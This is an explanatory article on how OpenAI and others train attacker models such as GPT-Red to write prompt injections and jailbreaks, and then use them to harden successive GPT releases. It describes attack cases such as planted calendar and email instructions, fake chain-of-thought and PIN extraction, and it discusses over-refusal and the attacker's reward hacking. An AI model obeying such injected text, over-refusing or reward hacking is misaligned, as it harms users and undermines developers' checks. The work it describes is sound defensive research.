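# Using red-team models to train successive GPT releases

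## Prompt injection, red-teaming and adversarial training

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its developer's consent, to find its weaknesses. Attacks on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are usually pieces of text, which people at first wrote by hand. Developers now also train language models to write these attacks. They use the attacker models to test a system before release, and they use the attacks to train the next system.

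OpenAI has documented the practice most fully. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained against its own earlier models and then used to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is the public announcement. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.6 resists these attacks far better than earlier releases. It is harder to establish whether the model has learned to resist attacks in general or mainly the kinds used in training.

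### How text becomes a command

An agent, meaning a language model that can take actions, receives text from many more sources than a plain chatbot, which has few besides the person typing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) or tool. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to fetch a web page. The model writes the call, the program runs, and its output is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation.

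Suppose Maya asks a calendar assistant what she has on tomorrow. The assistant retrieves four events, including an invitation from a stranger whose description tells any AI assistant to add the word "pineapple" to the title of every meeting that week. The calendar has worked correctly, but the model now has requests from Maya and a stranger in one stretch of text, both in ordinary English, and it has a tool for editing titles. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it will retitle Maya's meetings. A more harmful instruction delivered the same way could lead to forwarded tax documents or a bank transfer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, lists calendar invites alongside emails, attachments, shared documents and forums as places where an agent may encounter such instructions.

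The application labels the stranger's sentence as tool output, but nothing forces the model to act on that label. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare the situation to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. Older software had a version of this problem in SQL injection, where text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by no longer treating such input as privileged. That fix does not carry over cleanly to language models, because a model that never acted on anything in low-privilege text would be safe from injection but not very useful.

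Maya's invitation is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email, web page or file. The attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, which is why OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the technique to phishing. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and sends a chat message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, for example by persuading a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its pricing rules. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help that its content policy forbids, such as advice on writing malware. In their 2024 paper, Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak often contradicts no earlier instruction in the conversation, because it targets safety behaviour the model learned in training. A model that resists injections therefore does not automatically resist jailbreaks,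 and GPT-Red itself had less training on jailbreaks.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's answer to conflicting instructions is the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system, developer, user and tool text have descending authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write it as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting from the top. Then at each step

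Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it does not.

Among the responses that higher-priority instructions allow, the model chooses one that also satisfies the lower-priority instruction, if one exists. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model disregards the user's request.

Read literally, though, this procedure would let the assistant follow the stranger's instruction to rename the meetings. Nobody with more authority than the stranger has forbidden it, and the assistant could follow both instructions by listing tomorrow's events and renaming them. The Model Spec addresses this by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. The model should treat them as information unless a higher instruction delegates authority to them, as Maya would if she asked the assistant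 to do whatever the invitation requested. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this ranking in the August 2026 revision.) The 2024 paper achieved a similar result by counting merely off-topic instructions as ones to ignore, and by assuming, for training purposes, that every instruction found while browsing was unwanted.

The Model Spec describes how the model ought to behave, but the software does not enforce it, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The behaviour has to come from training, and someone has to measure whether the training worked.

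### Attack success rates

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which developers report in papers and in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model. The term can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

Attack success can be measured per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario combines one task, one place for the attack and one attacker goal. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all ten successes fall in the same scenario and 100% if one falls in each. The rate per scenario also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 63% for p = 1% and k = 100.

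Real results vary just as widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the formula above would predict breaks in about 80% of scenarios. The actual rate was much lower because the successes, or the attempts, were concentrated in some scenarios.

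The GPT-Red announcement gives one attack success rate per scenario and another per attempt. OpenAI reports that, in a replica of that competition, GPT-Red found working indirect prompt injections against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over attempts. The two rates differ in target model, attack type and unit of counting, so they don't show a fall from 84% to 0.05%. The per-scenario rate matters more when an attacker can retry freely, since one success per scenario is enough. The per-attempt rate matters more when an attacker has only one try, such as a single email that gets past a spam filter.

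### Training a model to resist

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example inputs, each paired with the response the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. The examples are fixed in advance, and each needs a complete, correct answer. The trained model tends to respond in the manner of the examples.

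Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but it doesn't require a reference answer. The model produces several responses to the same task, a grader (a short program or another language model) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each training task, together with its tools, the place where an attack may appear and the scoring rule, is called an environment. The persistent weakness of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

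Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, using supervised examples, reinforcement learning, or both. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Wallace and colleagues in 2024 took recorded examples of web browsing, injected instructions into the search results, and kept the answer from the clean page as the target. They combined these supervised examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with GPT-5-Mini. They placed an attack in a low-priority message, sampled several responses, and had a Python program check whether each response still obeyed the high-priority rule. For Maya's calendar, a supervised example would include the correct summary of her day, while a reinforcement-learning grader would reward any reply that listed the events without acting on their titles.

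Both versions can teach a model to over-refuse, which means turning down or ignoring legitimate requests. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" will score well on tests of password theft, but it will also refuse harmless requests that mention one. Guo and colleagues countered this with tasks in which the high-priority message states that the password is not confidential, so that a refusal counts as a failure. A fall in attack success rate means little without a test of this kind.

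### Why attacks written by people run short

In the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI says it does not rely on people to supply the attacks for this training because human red-teaming cannot produce the volume and diversity required. Human exercises yield good examples but take a long time to design and run. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) had already listed time and money among the drawbacks. It also notes that findings go out of date as models change, and that the work can harm red-teamers, who have to think like adversaries and spend time with harmful material.

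The public competition allows a rough check on these reasons. Its $40,000 prize pool brought in 8,648 successful attacks, at under five dollars each before staff and computing, so price alone does not look like the obstacle. The obstacle seems to be scarcity, since only about 60 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, or 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts. As a model becomes more resistant, people find fewer of the remaining failures that the next round of training needs. The successful attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 that were near-copies of one template, which presented the exchange as a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. For training, those 63 are close to a single attack family, a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same way.

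Wallace and colleagues argue in the GPT-Red paper that models also quickly overfit to a small fixed set of attacks, learning its specific patterns but staying vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to beat it. Testers try to detect this overfitting with held-out attacks, which they keep out of training. But a held-out attack from the same family as the training attacks is a weak check, since a model that has merely memorised the family will pass it.

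Automation directly addresses the need for more attacks but does less to make them varied. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. Researchers use the term mode collapse when an attacker model settles on one style of attack. A defender trained on that model's output sees more attacks than one trained on a small human set, but the range is just as narrow. Wallace and colleagues caution, in their own comparison with human red-teamers, that people may also still find whole classes of attack that a trained attacker misses. OpenAI continues to use human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

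### The parts an earlier model can play

When attackers are also models, "adversarially trained" can mean either trained to attack or hardened by training on attacks. OpenAI uses it for the hardened model. In its Atlas post, OpenAI announces "a newly adversarially trained model" for the browser agent and describes the separate attacker as trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI releases the hardened model to the public but keeps GPT-Red internal because it does not want the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red to reach real attackers. The same weights can go through both kinds of training. GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors before OpenAI turned a copy of it into GPT-Red.

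That is one of several ways in which an earlier model can contribute to a later one:

- It can provide the attacker's starting weights, as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI argues that an attacker built this way gets stronger whenever the underlying models improve in reasoning and planning.
- It can be the sparring partner, or in the usual term the defender model, the model under attack. GPT-Red practised against past GPT models up to and including GPT-5.5. A defender may be frozen, with weights that do not change, or it may train at the same time as the attacker, each against the other, which is self-play.
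- It can serve as simulator or judge. The Atlas attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the target agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, so that the attacker could revise before committing. In the 2024 work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a GPT-4 grader threw out training examples in which the injection had succeeded and spoiled the target answer.
- It can write the attacks. Guo and colleagues used a frozen attacker, an attacker model whose weights do not change while the defender trains, and let it revise each attack against the current version of the defender. GPT-Red and its precursors wrote attacks for production models. By this route the later model receives text to train on, and the attacker's weights stay out of it.

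## The documented record: which models supplied attacks for which releases

Researchers were using one language model to write attacks on another before ChatGPT existed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had a model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, then used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. They prompted some attacking models and trained others by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the chatbot replied offensively. The models trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies most often, but their questions were also the least varied. Most of one model's questions were about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

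Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took up that trade-off in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Rewarding only success pushes an attacker to repeat what worked before, so they first had a language model generate a long list of different goals, each with its own rule for judging success. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning then writes attacks for goals on the list. It earns a reward for reaching the goal and an additional reward for differing from its earlier attempts. They tested the method on indirect prompt injections and jailbreaks. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues place both studies among earlier work that either prompted its attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few environments.

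Both studies are about finding failures. In late 2025, OpenAI began to describe how it used the failures a trained attacker had found.

### The Atlas attacker and its response loop

In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, the model views web pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained a language model to find indirect prompt injections against this agent, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that model found.

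The attacker tests its drafts on the simulator while it is still reasoning about the problem, and gets back the agent's full reasoning and actions. If the agent read a planted email and then went back to its work, the attacker can see where the agent turned away and what it was reasoning about at the time, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. The attacker can then rewrite that part of the draft and run the simulation again, several times if needed. OpenAI also trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, so it improves from one problem to the next as well as from draft to draft.

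OpenAI's attacker can read the target model's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users, and OpenAI relies on this advantage to keep its attacker ahead of real ones. But the attacker may come to depend on that reasoning, and the injections it finds may not be the ones an outsider would find first.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning mainly because the harms it wanted to find take many steps. To make an agent send an email or a bank transfer, the attacker has to guide it through a long sequence, and it learns only at the end whether the attack worked. Most earlier automated red-teaming, as OpenAI describes it, found simpler failures, such as a particular string in the output or a single unwanted tool call. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also argues that this kind of training resembles what a persistent human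 attacker does, and that it can keep improving the search by using more computing power.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the planted email, treats its text as an authoritative instruction, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of ever writing the reply.

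When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI begins what it calls a rapid response loop. It trains updated versions of the agent against the injection, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. One pass through the loop produced the hardened model that OpenAI had sent to all Atlas users by the time of the post. Engineers also use the attack records to change parts of the system outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions placed in its context. The loop can also start with an outside attack. When OpenAI sees someone using a technique against its products, it can imitate the technique internally and build defences against it.

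The post establishes that the loop exists and that its output reached users, but not how much the loop helped, because OpenAI gives no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update. OpenAI also shipped stronger safeguards alongside the new model, so even a measured improvement for users would not have isolated the effect of training. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. This is decent evidence that the attacker went beyond what people had already written down, though the post does not give the size of the campaign.

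### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's two accounts give different starting points for the practice in the main GPT line. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that OpenAI trained progressively stronger precursors of GPT-Red and used them in training each successive production model "since GPT-5.2". OpenAI's GPT-Red announcement contains nearly the same sentence, with GPT-5.3 in place of GPT-5.2.

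Reading "since GPT-5.2" as "after GPT-5.2" doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Wallace and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that precursor attacks went into reinforcement learning "as early as GPT-5.2". The dates, however, suggest that the work began after GPT-5.2 was released. Both documents place it within "the last six months", which from July 2026 reaches back to January, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Perhaps a small number of early attacks went into GPT-5.2 and the announcement covers only regular use, or perhaps "six months" is approximate.

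The disagreement hardly affects GPT-5.6, but it does affect which earlier model to use as a baseline. GPT-5.1 is the safer choice because Wallace and colleagues describe it as trained to follow the instruction hierarchy but without self-play. GPT-5.2 may already have had some self-play training, so using it as the baseline could understate the effect.

OpenAI does not name the precursors in the announcement or say how many it trained. The Atlas attacker is a plausible candidate because it dates from the same month as GPT-5.2 and, like GPT-Red, refined its attacks by trying drafts on the target. But OpenAI does not connect it to GPT-Red in the announcement.

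The announcement credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering one attack family, fake chain-of-thought. The hostile text imitates a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that the model under attack treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. According to Wallace and colleagues, another research group found the same family at about the same time. The overlap suggests that a trained attacker can find weaknesses that outsiders will also find, which is what a developer needs it to do.

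The record is clearest for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-Red and then used that model to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training.

OpenAI also used attacks to improve the safeguards around GPT-5.6, which are separate from the model's weights. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says it strengthened these safeguards partly by improving their coverage of universal jailbreaks that intensive automated red-teaming had found. The safeguards include classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. A jailbreak may therefore fail against the product because a safeguard blocked it, even if the model itself is as vulnerable as before. For Astra, OpenAI says it invested further in the model's own resistance.

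### GPT-6 and after

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after GPT-5.6. OpenAI writes in the prompt injection section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model "continues to scale our GPT‑Red approach", which it explains as adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent. It does not say there whether the agent was GPT-Red, a later version or a different model.

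In the card's section on jailbreaks, OpenAI reports testing Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that "attacker models, such as GPT-Red" had written against past GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI defines as one it did not use to generate training data. This suggests that other attackers did generate training data for jailbreaks. GPT-Red is the only attacker the passage names, so it probably supplied some of that data, but OpenAI doesn't say so. If it did, OpenAI had extended the method to jailbreaks since GPT-5.6, for which Wallace and colleagues mention only prompt injections among the GPT-Red attacks used in training.

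In its July announcement, OpenAI promised stronger future versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the Astra release, mentions new rounds of automated red-teaming with "our latest internal red-teaming attackers". It doesn't name these attackers, which could be a successor to GPT-Red, GPT-Red itself or a mixture. It describes them as checking Astra's improvements and doesn't state whether they also helped produce those improvements.

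OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. According to an appendix to the Astra card, they "use the same types of data and training" as Astra. This implies adversarial training with an automated attacker, but not necessarily with the same attacks. On 7 October OpenAI released updated versions, which it documented in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) writes in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the update kept the safety improvements made for Astra and refreshed the safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. Bao also connects the prompt-injection results to GPT-Red, but in a single sentence that covers both the testing method and adversarial training, so the report doesn't establish which model wrote the training attacks.

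No attacker can be assigned with any confidence to either of the next two releases. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The use of an addendum instead of a separate card is only weak evidence that Terra was made by largely the same methods as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers new versions of Astra and Sol.

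In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays from the GPT-6.2 card that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during development and responded by adjusting the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. Resistance trained into one release evidently does not carry over to the next by itself. OpenAI's adjustment also differs from adversarial training, because it changes which requests a model refuses, whereas training on attacks is supposed to help the model recognise a forbidden request in disguise.

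The table sets out the source of the training attacks for each release.

| Release | Date | Attacker behind the training attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | No self-play attacker; instruction-hierarchy training only | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Disputed: GPT-Red precursors according to the paper, but the announcement starts at GPT-5.3 | Wallace and colleagues; OpenAI, GPT-Red announcement |
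| Atlas browser agent | December 2025 | Unnamed attacker trained by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, Atlas post |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | GPT-Red precursors | Wallace and colleagues; OpenAI, GPT-Red announcement |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | GPT-Red | Wallace and colleagues; OpenAI, GPT-Red announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Automated agent following the "GPT-Red approach"; not named | OpenAI, Astra card |
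| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026; updated 7 October | Same types of data and training as Astra (stated for the September versions) | OpenAI, Astra card |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Not established | OpenAI, Terra addendum (date only) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Not established | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 card (date only) |

### Attacks used only for testing

Many of the attacks in these documents never went into training. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also tested the model on attacks people had written for the public competition described earlier.

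For Astra, OpenAI used the held-out attacker's half of the fixed jailbreak prompts and a set of attackers that could converse with the model and change tactics over several turns. OpenAI describes these multi-turn attackers as held out and "quite different from the attackers used for training". Gray Swan, an outside company, contributed 1,810 attacks selected from competitions it had run earlier in 2026.

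Astra's training follows the GPT-Red approach, and OpenAI's internal prompt-injection tests for Astra are the automated GPT-Red evaluations it introduced with GPT-5.6. To judge how well Astra resists other kinds of attacker, good results on the multi-turn test or against Gray Swan's attacks would therefore be better evidence than good results on these internal tests.

Attacks found in testing can also be used later to build defences. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks against the model together with its safeguards. Its red-teamers could often see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which is similar to the access the Atlas attacker had. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The estimate includes only the compute used to run the model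 under attack, not the attackers.

The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI put "mitigations" in place, which could mean further training of the model or changes to the filters around it. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. Developers have usually had a chance to fix old jailbreaks by then, so a rerun mostly checks that the fixes still hold and can't show how the model would do against a new method.

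### Google and Anthropic

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Shi and colleagues, describes a related process for Gemini, in which Google continuously runs a suite of automated attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. In the central scenario, Gemini is working for a user with tools like email, and the conversation contains private information such as a passport number. The attacker controls some of the text that Gemini retrieves and tries to make Gemini send the private information out through a tool call. The attacks adapt by revising an injection over many tries.

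Google then fine-tuned Gemini on injections from its automated attacks, so that the model would ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. This feedback from attack to training resembles the Atlas loop. The main difference is that Google's suite searches for a better injection each time, whereas OpenAI trained the attacker's own weights, so that what it learns on one problem is available for the next. Shi and colleagues also call for testing the fine-tuned model with adaptive attacks, because a fixed set can make a defence look stronger than it is.

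Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train Claude against prompt injections. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply.

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work as an example of the common method, which takes attacks from human red-teamers, prompted language models or real incidents. They fault this method for the overfitting described earlier. They group the Gemini study with earlier work on narrow goals and few environments. These descriptions come from a competitor and concern how the attacks were made. They don't establish whether a broader and more expensive attacker produces a more robust model. Testing that would require comparing attackers while keeping the defender and the tests the same.

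## How GPT-Red was trained and how its attacks reached GPT-5.6

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red by self-play against a group of defender models. It then stopped training GPT-Red, had the finished model write prompt injections, and used those injections in training GPT-5.6. Both stages used reinforcement learning and drew on the same environments, and in both a GPT model learned to resist attacks. But the defenders in self-play were used to train GPT-Red, and OpenAI doesn't suggest in either of its accounts that any of them became GPT-5.6.

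### Starting weights, opponents and compute

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Starting with a capable model matters because an attacker too weak to break any defender would always score zero and have nothing to learn from. In the self-play procedure Wallace and colleagues describe, both sides start as strong reasoning models.

GPT-Red trained against past GPT models, including GPT-5.5, the model it started from. OpenAI used several opponents because the attacker's mode often collapsed in preliminary experiments with only one. When opponents are robust in different ways, an attacker does better by finding out where its current opponent is weak.

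Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders both as past models and as models that train at the same time as GPT-Red. OpenAI probably kept training copies of the past models. It may have frozen some, as it did in an early experiment with nine defenders, but Wallace and colleagues don't say so for the final run.

OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into the run to preserve GPT-Red's instruction following, honesty and ability to work interactively in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These skills matter in an attacker because GPT-Red has to operate tools for long stretches and keep to each exercise's restrictions on its attacks.

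The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind. They give no absolute figure, so the comparison is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of how much computing power another developer would need to repeat the work.

### One round of self-play

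Training repeats the same round many times. In each round, the training program does the following:

1. It samples an environment, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defender models.
2. It chooses a place where an attack could appear, usually the response to a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal that suits the task. One such goal is to make the defender send an API key (a password that programs use) to an outside web address.
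3. It runs the attacker, which tests drafts on the defender and then submits one final attack.
4. It checks that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
5. It inserts the attack in the chosen place and resumes the defender from that point.
6. It scores both models.
7. It uses reinforcement learning to update both models on what they did and how they scored.

The program discards the test runs from the drafting stage and bases the attacker's reward on a fresh run of the defender. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. If a final attack works with probability q, its expected reward is q, even if it worked in every test run. Reliable attacks therefore earn more reward on average, and testing a promising draft more than once helps the attacker find them.

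Resuming the defender partway through saves effort. If the attack is on a web page, the defender has already searched for that page and asked to read it, so rounds aren't wasted on the defender opening a different page.

### What the attacker can change and what it knows

A threat model defines what an attacker can do and what it knows. Under the threat model for indirect prompt injections, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of files that carry no special authority. When the defender searches the web, GPT-Red can replace a single search result. When the defender makes slides, GPT-Red can add or alter a few files that the task doesn't depend on, such as downloaded market reports. GPT-Red cannot edit the user's AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for a coding agent, because it counts as privileged.

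Despite these limits, GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it is about to alter. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the token log-likelihoods, which show the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. These can show that a failed draft came close to working.

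Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red never inspects the defender's weights. But a stranger who sends someone a calendar invitation doesn't know what the recipient will ask their assistant, and can't see the assistant's steps afterwards. The threat model is therefore realistic about where an attack can appear, but it gives the attacker more knowledge than a real one would usually have. This extra knowledge is useful for training because it should uncover more failures for the same effort, but it also makes GPT-Red's success rates a poor estimate of what an ordinary criminal would achieve.

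### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI built most of these environments by converting tasks it already used to teach models useful skills. For example, a task might have a model answer a question by searching the web, with a grader checking the answer. To turn this into an attack environment, OpenAI interrupts one of the model's tool calls and lets the attacker edit part of the tool's response. The environment also needs a goal for the attacker and a way to check whether the attack achieved it. The original grader can still judge whether the defender answered the question.

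This approach lets OpenAI add attack environments as it adds ordinary training tasks, because it can convert each new kind of work into them. The defenders also practise resisting attacks while doing the kinds of work that production models do.

| Kind of task | What the attacker can edit |
|---|---|
| Chat with a rule in a higher-priority message | One lower-priority message, from the user or the developer |
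| Web browsing, from quick searches to long research | The text of one website |
| Connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar | One tool response, such as an email body or event description |
| Tools supplied by a developer | The output of one tool that returns third-party content |
| Coding | Selected local files, or one tool response |
| Operating a computer through screenshots | A fixed region of a web page, such as an advertisement or a comment block |
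| Search results and documents that contain images | One added or replaced image |
| Jailbreaks | The user's messages in a conversation |

The chat tasks extend the dataset that Guo and colleagues built for training models on the instruction hierarchy. For each task, a language model wrote a simple high-priority rule (such as never revealing a PIN), a short Python grader, and sample answers that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks whose graders sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed these by hand. OpenAI's extended version for GPT-Red covers more kinds of instruction, more target behaviours and more languages.

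For the image tasks, GPT-Red can call OpenAI's image generator, and its final attack must be a picture. When it replaces an image, the new one must preserve the facts the user needs. Otherwise the defender could fail because those facts were missing rather than because it followed the injected instructions. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a fake web address in the design, meant to draw out private data.

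In a jailbreak task, the attacker starts from a conversation and tries to steer it towards forbidden help. The conversation might begin with a request to debug ordinary software and move towards help with malware. Some tasks allow the attacker only one message, while others let it build up to the harmful request over several turns.

### How GPT-Red tests its drafts

GPT-Red works inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. GPT-Red has a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool called defender_model. It saves a draft attack in a file and passes the file's location to defender_model. The harness then puts the draft in its assigned place, runs the defender, and returns the results, which can include a record of the defender's steps, the log-likelihoods, and feedback from other language models acting as judges.

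GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, which takes fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than rewriting the whole attack. GPT-Red can also write a program that fills in a template many times or combines several attack strategies. For attacks that span several messages, a more complex version of the tool continues the same conversation with the defender from one call to the next.

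Some of the recorded searches are systematic. In one, GPT-Red had to get a defender to reveal a secret PIN, and it used successive queries to split the possible PINs into groups and narrow them down.

In another, the defender had to pick out the first car brand named in a message, and GPT-Red tried to make it pick the second. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five wordings five times each. Four wordings fooled the defender every time and the other fooled it once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. Because the script ran the tests, GPT-Red had to read only a short tally of the 25 results. The ordinary tool would have required a separate call for each variation, and the replies would have filled up GPT-Red's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.

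The draft-and-test loop comes from Guo and colleagues, whose frozen attacker had a fixed budget of tool calls. They ended their March 2026 paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time. GPT-Red is trained this way, and it also learns to use the loop well.

### How the rewards work

For indirect prompt injections, the attacker earns its reward if the attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns its reward if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Wallace and colleagues give these rewards in words. A simple version in symbols uses three quantities, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: V for whether the attack is valid, S for whether it achieves the attacker's goal, and T for whether the defender completes the user's task. For a valid attack, the rewards are then

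attacker's reward = V × S

defender's reward = (1 − S) × T

The two rewards don't always add up to the same total. If the defender ignores the injection but fails to finish its task, both sides get zero. A defender that stops work whenever a web page looks suspicious will therefore score badly, which discourages over-refusal. A defender that finishes the user's task but also obeys the injection gets zero too. The attacker gets no reward for merely confusing the defender, unless confusion was its goal.

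In the chat tasks, a program usually checks whether the defender followed the higher-priority rule. The rewards there are often symmetrical, so one side wins and the other loses.

Jailbreaks are harder to score because an answer can be partly harmful. OpenAI uses a rubric that measures how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or by giving a safe version of the help.

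Under the rubric alone, a flat refusal would score at least as well as a careful and useful answer. The injection rewards avoid this weakness, and OpenAI's other training tasks may correct for it. It also matters less for GPT-5.6, because the GPT-Red attacks in its training were apparently all prompt injections.

### Why OpenAI has to reject some attacks

Like other models trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-Red can learn to reward hack. A real attacker who controls a web page can write anything on it, but can't change how the search tool works or how its results are formatted. If GPT-Red could change the tool or the format in training, it might learn to win by forging parts of the conversation that no real attacker could reach. The defenders would then train against attacks that could never happen.

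OpenAI filters out these attacks with ordinary programs and language models. A program can check that an altered tool response still has the expected format and stays under a length limit. OpenAI applies two more filters to jailbreaks. One rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something superficial, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing materially new. The other rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

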